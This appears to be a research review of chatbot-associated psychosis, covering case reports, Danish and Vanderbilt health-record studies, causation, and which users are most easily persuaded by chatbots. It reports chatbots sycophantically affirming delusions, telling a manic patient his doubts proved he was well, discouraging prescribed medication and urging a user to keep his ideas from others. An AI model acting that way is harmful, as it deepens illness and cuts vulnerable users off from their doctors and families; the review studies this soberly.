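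No one knows whether GPT-4o's users kept other beliefs they had formed with its help. Those beliefs should have lasted if users had adopted them as their own, but weakened after the model disappeared if they depended on regular reinforcement. The effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements weakened in this way within a week. When a company next retires a popular model, it could survey consenting users about their beliefs beforehand and again several months later, and compare those who relied on that model with similar users of another.

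## Clinical reports and health records on delusions

Chat logs rarely show whether a user was ill before the conversations began. Psychiatrists can examine the person, question the family and test for other causes, so their reports include some of the information missing from the logs. But they only see people who reach a clinic, and they often can't read the chats.

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. It can involve hallucinations, such as hearing voices, but most reports about chatbots concern delusions. Live Science describes delusions as false beliefs that people hold very strongly even when evidence contradicts them. Delusions can also occur in mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep little.

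"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". This term leaves open whether the chatbot caused the illness.

### From a hypothesis to case reports

In a 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, he thought the realism of the conversations could contribute, as could the complexity of the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. His examples were hypothetical, but users and relatives then began writing to him about real cases, as Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports.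 In a later editorial, he asked clinicians to publish case reports.

Newspapers published cases before medical journals did. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises American press reports, including one about a 56-year-old man whose ordinary use of ChatGPT became delusional within a few months. The chatbot told him he was right when he said he felt watched.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first clinical reports, describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and ADHD who had never been psychotic. She was taking a prescription stimulant and was badly short of sleep when she first used GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital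 resurrection tools" were emerging. After another sleepless night, she went into hospital believing she could communicate with him.

She recovered, but the delusion returned three months later. She had again slept little, had restarted the stimulant and was no longer taking an antipsychotic. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Encouragement wasn't necessary the second time, although a delusion may return more easily than it first forms. They still conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the first delusion develop.

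### One case from beginning to end

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is based on unusually good evidence: a hospital assessment, the partner's account, the patient's later recollections and a transcript that continues until he was in the emergency department.

The patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He was under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total.

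The transcript begins after the event, with him asking how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. He then told ChatGPT that he had reached exceptional insight and was confident about leaving his job for a career in music. He asked whether he had "completed life", whether he had created a parallel universe and whether his ideas could make him a billionaire.

The chatbot sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also told him that he had completed the first level of enlightenment and might be at the frontier of human consciousness, and it suggested ways to promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. This made his doubt seem like evidence that he was well. After he reached hospital,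 it told him that other people could mistake an inner awakening for mania or psychosis, which gave him a reason to discount the doctors' opinion.

He later wrote that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it as a source. During the episode he grew attached to it and began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. His account fits the model of learned trust, but he wrote it after hospital staff had taught him about the limits of AI advice, which may have influenced his explanation.

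His partner and a friend took him to the emergency department. He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced his decision. Doctors then detained him under mental health law. On the ward, he agreed to take the drug, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and later spent six weeks in a private clinic, where he stopped olanzapine again but continued to recover. He stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less.

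Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed, because he gave up drugs, slept more, received treatment and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. The evidence that the chatbot affected his decision about olanzapine is better, since he gave its advice as a reason at the time, although people with mania often refuse medication anyway.

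One man had used AI for years, but a woman in San Francisco had never used a chatbot until the days when her delusion formed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived at hospital with a slight fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness. A long relationship doesn't seem necessary for a delusion to form, and we can't tell from these cases whether one increases the risk.

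### Searches of health records

Clinicians tend to publish striking cases, so case reports don't show how common the problem is. Two teams have searched health records instead. In the first study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. At least one of these terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two readers judged that chatbot use was potentially harmful for 38 of them, and delusions were the main problem for 11 of those 38. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

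The second study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched mental health patients' notes for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After reading the notes, they were left with 73 patients. In 28 cases, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis. Another 17 patients had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

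| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Cases linking chatbot use to delusions or psychosis | 11 | 28 |
| Share of patients | 0.020%, or 1 in 4,900 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,700 |

These shares don't measure the risk of using a chatbot. The searches missed patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots or didn't record the answer, and the totals include people who never used one. But a note linking a chatbot to a delusion doesn't prove the chatbot made it worse. The number of relevant notes rose over time in Denmark, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

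Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures differ by a factor of five. OpenAI's estimate also covers such signs from any cause in a single week, whereas the Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and only cases in which a chatbot seemed to play a part.

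#### What "first episode" means

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. The same was true of 3 of 17 patients (18%) who had used AI harmlessly and 8 of 28 (29%) who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask new patients more questions about daily life, and so hear about chatbots more often.

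A first psychotic episode may follow other mental health problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show that most of these patients were mentally healthy until chatbots made them ill.

The researchers also classified the role of AI as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in previously healthy people in three. One case fitted no category. They note that nobody has validated these categories clinically.

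Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy, in May 2024. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbot use was growing.

### What psychologists report

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. In the same group, 68% said patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% said patients used one to reinforce healthy coping skills.

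The 15% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far smaller. Suppose each psychologist sees 50 patients who use chatbots, and each patient has the same chance of developing a problem. If 15% of psychologists have seen at least one such patient, each patient's chance is about 0.3%. With 10 patients per psychologist, it is about 1.6%.

The survey also doesn't distinguish psychologists with one affected patient from those with several. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Some of these patients may also be in the Vanderbilt records study.

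Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those who had seen a worrying case may have been more willing to answer. "Distorted thinking" is also a much broader term than "delusion", and psychologists often use it for ordinary habits such as expecting the worst.

### Did the chatbot cause the illness?

A link between chatbot use and psychosis could have several explanations, each predicting different evidence. A chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could bring on an illness sooner, make it worse, or merely supply the subject of a delusion that would have formed anyway. People could also use chatbots more because they are already ill.

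| Explanation | What comes first | New cases in the population | If the person stops using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the illness | Heavy use, then symptoms | Rise | May recover, especially if they stop early |
| It speeds or worsens the illness | Mild symptoms, then heavy use, then severe symptoms | May rise for a while as cases appear sooner | Symptoms should ease |
| It supplies only the content | Either | No change | Delusion continues or changes subject |
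| Illness increases use | Symptoms, then heavy use | No change | Little effect |

The published case that most strongly suggests a chatbot caused delusions may be one that Danish psychiatrists described in August 2026. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next four weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He used no drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full-time.

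He was also finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and mania often begins at around his age, so he might have become ill without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists learned how large a part the chatbot had played only after he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. The article could have influenced his view of the cause, but ChatGPT did repeatedly support his beliefs in the full chat log. He had mentioned ChatGPT on admission, but nobody followed it up, so someone searching his hospital notes might have missed its importance.

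Most of the Vanderbilt cases fit the idea that chatbots worsen an existing or emerging illness. The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis tells Columbia Magazine that clinicians have long seen patients' delusions deepen after extended time online with material that affirms those delusions. Chatbots may have a similar effect, but they can also tailor the affirming material to one person's delusion.

Delusions have also long incorporated new technology, as Pierre and colleagues point out. Twenty-eight Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, which suggests that people can develop such delusions without talking to a chatbot.

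*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which illness clearly came before heavy use. A 19-year-old man already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after his diagnosis and six weeks of treatment. The chatbot can't have caused his first symptoms, but it could have interfered with his recovery.

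More than one explanation can be right, even for the same person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy. If both are necessary, the same chatbot might not harm a well-rested user, and a sleep-deprived user might recover if nobody encouraged their ideas.

Clinics that treat first episodes of psychosis could provide better evidence by asking every new patient about chatbot use before the first symptoms and comparing the answers with those of similar people who aren't ill. Dated chat logs would help, because patients may not remember whether their suspicions or their long conversations with chatbots came first. Researchers could also randomly assign patients who already use chatbots to receive usual care, either alone or with help cutting down. If the patients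 who got this help recovered faster, that would be strong evidence that chatbot use prolongs the illness.

#### Has psychosis become more common?

No one knows whether chatbots have raised the incidence of psychosis (new cases each year relative to the population). The two records studies can't show this because they counted notes that mention AI rather than all new cases. Shah and Morrin write that researchers still need to do population-level studies.

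Even in good national figures, stable incidence would rule out a large effect from chatbots but not a small one. If a country normally has 2,500 new cases a year, chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 50, so 50 additional cases caused by chatbots could go unnoticed, while 500 would be hard to miss. A rise in incidence could also come from drug use or changes in diagnosis.

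Courts may have to consider the question of causation before researchers settle it. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had caused severe harm, including psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. The complaints present only one side, but if the cases proceed, they could bring together complete chat logs and medical records.

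### What users brought and what chatbots added

In most of these cases, the user brought up the theme and the chatbot developed it, which is closer to amplifying a belief than steering the user towards one. The woman in San Francisco asked about her brother before ChatGPT mentioned digital resurrection. But a chatbot can add a great deal to a vague idea. Jutla and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice and later asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, like a Ouija board. It replied that "guardians" were responding, an idea that seems to have come from the chatbot, and she came to believe that one of them was her true partner.

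The Vanderbilt researchers placed none of the 28 cases in their "coauthor" category, which was for delusions that a user and a chatbot develop together. Because they worked from clinical notes rather than transcripts, this is only weak evidence of how often such delusions occur.

The beliefs, which concerned a dead brother, a spiritual awakening and a plan to defeat tariffs, had too little in common to amount to a shift in public opinion. But in two of the cases, ChatGPT pushed the user away from other sources of advice, although nobody appears to have designed it to do this. It urged the Danish student to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand him, and it discouraged the man in his thirties from taking the drug his doctors had prescribed.

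## Which users are more easily influenced

Few chatbot users develop delusions, which raises the question of why those few do. Research on "vulnerable users" often doesn't distinguish between who uses chatbots heavily, who becomes attached to them, and whose beliefs change.

Loneliness could predict heavy chatbot use, and perhaps attachment, without predicting belief change. For example, lonely people might discuss politics with a chatbot 20 times a month and other people five times. If the chatbot has made its whole case by the third conversation, both groups might move 6 points towards its view. Trust could predict belief change even if trusting and sceptical people used the chatbot equally often. Trusting people might move 9 points, for instance, and sceptical people 3.

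Questionnaires can blur these differences. The seven statements in Kirk and colleagues' weekly measures of attachment included one about sadness that the conversations were over and one about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice. Someone can follow a chatbot's recipe without feeling attached to the chatbot, so a score that combined these two statements would be hard to interpret.

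The table shows the main trial results on individual traits. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

| Trait | Outcome | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models | Self-reported change of opinion | Strongest predictor | Carrillo and colleagues, four weekly conversations |
| Agreeableness, extraversion, need for cognition | Self-reported change of opinion | More change with higher scores | Carrillo and colleagues |
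| Need for cognition | Whether the AI changed the person's answer | 3.9 pp less often per standard deviation | Jones and colleagues, five conversations in one session |
| Trust in the chatbot | Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.13 | Fang and colleagues, four weeks of daily use |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.04 | Fang and colleagues |
| Earlier use of AI companions | Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.12 | Fang and colleagues |
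| Age | Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.02 | Fang and colleagues |
| Tendency to become attached to people | Loneliness (1–4) | +0.11 | Fang and colleagues |
| Loneliness | Seeing Replika as human | Correlation of 0.03, not significant | Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days of daily use |
| Wish for company | Seeing Replika as human | Correlation of 0.40 | Guingrich and Graziano |

The figures from Fang and colleagues are regression coefficients from the March 2025 version of their paper. They may not be comparable with each other, because trust and age have different units. Most of the analyses in the table were exploratory, and researchers who test many traits will find some links by chance.

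### Trust in AI

Carrillo and colleagues measured trust before each Talk2AI conversation, so that day's conversation can't have affected it, although earlier ones could have. The outcome measure is weaker, because people who admire chatbots may overestimate their influence, and participants reported changes of opinion that didn't appear in their conviction ratings. The conspiracy experiments are better evidence because they measured belief before and after the conversation. In those experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more.

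People who trust an assistant more are not necessarily more easily persuaded by it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined how a conversation with an AI assistant changed people's confidence in experts. Agreeable and conscientious people trusted the assistant more, but none of the personality traits predicted how much people's confidence in experts changed. People who knew more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence, but they were not measurably harder to persuade.

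Talk2AI's result on agreeableness may therefore partly reflect how people answer surveys. Agreeable people may be easier to persuade, or just more willing to tell researchers that a conversation had an effect.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, trust in the chatbot was linked to dependence on it, but the dependence may have come first. Participants rated their trust, and how much they saw the chatbot as a friend, at the end of the four weeks. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a review of why people respond so differently to chatbots, mistakenly describes the link as an effect of "baseline trust".

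### Loneliness, attachment and seeing a chatbot as human

There is little evidence that loneliness, the trait people most often associate with AI companions, makes people easier to influence. In the Replika trial, people who were lonelier at the start were no more likely to see the chatbot as human, but with only 78 people in the chatbot group, the trial could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.25. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues in which lonelier people saw chatbots as more human, trusted them more and felt more connected to them.

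Guingrich and Graziano suggest that how easily a person is influenced depends on whether they want company at the moment. Someone who has been lonely for years may distrust other people and have stopped looking for contact, so they could score high on loneliness but low on the wish to connect. An earlier experiment by Nicholas Epley and colleagues supports a role for social need. Participants who were told they were likely to end up alone attributed more of a mind to machines.

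In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, and so were people who avoid their own emotions. The trial did not link attachment style to dependence on ChatGPT, but earlier use of AI companions predicted it. Fang and colleagues suggest that people carry over habits from one chatbot to another, but people prone to dependence may also have been more likely to try a companion.

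None of these results concerns beliefs about anything but the chatbot. Social isolation could matter more for beliefs, because an isolated person hears fewer objections to what a chatbot tells them. In the simulations of delusional spirals, the user had no source of evidence besides the chatbot. But no trial has compared how much isolated and well-connected people change their beliefs after the same conversations.

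### Does the trait lead to the use?

A 2026 survey of chatbot users by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu from the one behind the quiz experiments) found that people who used chatbots more often were more attached to them. According to Fabes and colleagues, the more attached users reported higher well-being but lower self-concept clarity, meaning a less clear and stable sense of who they are. People who are unsure of themselves may hold their opinions less firmly, which could make them easier to influence.

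The survey can't show whether the attachment or the unclear sense of self came first. Suppose 40% of attached users and 20% of other users have an unclear sense of self. Three different histories could produce those figures. The rate may have started at 20% in both groups, then risen among attached users because a chatbot that agreed with every passing idea unsettled some of them. Or perhaps nobody's sense of self changed, and people who were already unsure of themselves became attached more often because the chatbot described them in flattering terms. A divorce could also have caused both the confusion and the attachment.

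Surveying people twice helps establish which came first, but it doesn't rule out the divorce as the explanation. Random assignment can show whether use changes the trait, as in the Replika trial. On the first day, the two groups wanted company about equally. After a week, the people assigned to Replika wanted it more than those assigned to word games (1.95 versus 1.46 on a 5-point scale). The difference was similar after two weeks but was no longer significant after three. Using Replika could therefore increase people's desire for company, at least for a while, and that desire was the trait that best predicted seeing Replika as human. A survey of existing users would not have separated the effect of the trait from the effect of using Replika.

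### Teenagers and older adults

The age groups that use chatbots most may not be the ones most influenced by them. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were ten times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. But when Fang and colleagues asked adults of different ages to use ChatGPT every day, the older ones became more dependent on it. In Talk2AI, older participants saw the chatbot as more human and were more convinced of their initial arguments, but age was not an important predictor of reported opinion change.

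These results provide little evidence about the very old. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 on average, Talk2AI recruited nobody over 69, and older people who volunteer for a month of chatbot conversations are probably unusual for their age.

There is evidence on how teenagers use chatbots, but hardly any on whether chatbots change their beliefs. Talk2AI and the Replika trial included only adults. In the Common Sense Media survey, less happy children were more likely to turn to a chatbot first with their feelings, which suggests that some of the children who most need good advice rely on chatbots for it. Teenagers may also be easier to influence because many of their opinions are still unsettled, but this is an inference from the Bennington studies of students in their late teens and twenties.

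### Why need for cognition is a puzzle

People who enjoy thinking reported more opinion change in Talk2AI, although one might expect them to be harder to persuade because they examine arguments instead of relying on impressions such as a confident tone.

The way chatbots persuade could explain this. In the experiments with human persuaders, the AI's advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims it could make. Someone who enjoys working through a 294-word reply takes in more of those claims than someone who skims it, and so has more reason to change their mind if the arguments are good. This fits established theories of persuasion, in which careful thinkers respond more to the quality of an argument.

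But Jones and colleagues found the opposite when they combined three of their experiments. People with a higher need for cognition were less likely to be persuaded. The link with changes in confidence remained significant after correction for testing ten traits, while the link with changed answers narrowly missed significance. They also explain their result by the density of the AI's arguments, suggesting that resisting them takes effort that some people are unwilling to make.

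The most plausible explanation for the positive and negative results is that the effect depends on whether the AI's arguments are sound. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI often defended wrong answers to questions about physics or probability, and a determined participant could find the flaw. Talk2AI's chatbots instead criticised arguments about topics such as climate change, and that criticism may often have been fair. If this explanation is right, need for cognition should make people easier to persuade of true answers and harder to persuade of false ones. The results may also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. People who enjoy thinking may simply notice and report small changes in their views.

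Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly, but the AI persuaded them about as often as it persuaded others.

### Are only a vulnerable few affected?

Carrillo and colleagues found that people with certain traits reported more change. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, that language models can persuade only psychologically susceptible people. The trial had no control group, so it couldn't have shown that everyone else was unaffected. In the conspiracy experiments, even people with minimal trust in AI became less convinced of the theories.

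How easily people are influenced also depends on how sure they are about the question. Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were right but only 50% confident, the AI talked them out of the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% when they were 90% confident. Almost everyone is unsure about something, so the same person may be easy to persuade about probability and very hard to persuade about abortion.

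The claim is more plausible for severe harm. In the Vanderbilt records, 61% of the patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use were having a first episode, and many of the published cases involved drugs, lost sleep or earlier mental illness. Only a minority showed symptoms of dependence on AI in the five-week trial by M. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025). At the end, 13 of the 89 people encouraged to use a chatbot for emotional and social conversations had at least one of five symptoms, as did 9 of the 60 who carried on as normal (14.8% overall). The two groups' shares are almost identical, so the extra conversations don't seem to have caused the symptoms, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

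Ordinary trials are bad at telling a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few people. In the earlier example, a companion moved 5% of participants by 20 points, which shifted the average by 1 point. If individual changes would otherwise have a standard deviation of 20 points, the affected minority raises it only to about 20.5. A trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in the average, and nearly 15,000 to have the same chance of detecting the wider spread.

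The traits measured so far can't identify the members of such a minority in advance, which makes them harder to protect. Talk2AI's best statistical model used personality, trust, demographics and features of the conversation, but its predictions of reported opinion change were typically off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. In a second type of model, measured features explained 17% of the variation. Allowing for stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%, so people differed consistently in ways the questionnaires mostly missed. Some of those differences may just reflect how each person tends to use the rating scale.

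Statistical models can also overstate how well they predict who is influenced. Guingrich and Graziano used 29 measures from the first day to predict who would see Replika as human. One model explained 75% of the variation, but a more cautious method, designed to work for new people, explained only 35%. Age, extraversion and mental health were predictors only in the first model. They also compared 31 people who scored worse on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and mental health with the other 47. The vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their relationships, although a comparison this small would probably have missed a difference below about 0.65 standard deviations.

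If the harm is rare, even a good test would mostly flag people who would not be harmed. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 would develop a serious false belief, and a questionnaire flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags would develop such a belief. It could also miss people with no psychiatric history, such as the Danish student. Changes during use, such as several nights with little sleep or a sudden rise in hours spent chatting, may be better warning signs than any trait measured beforehand.
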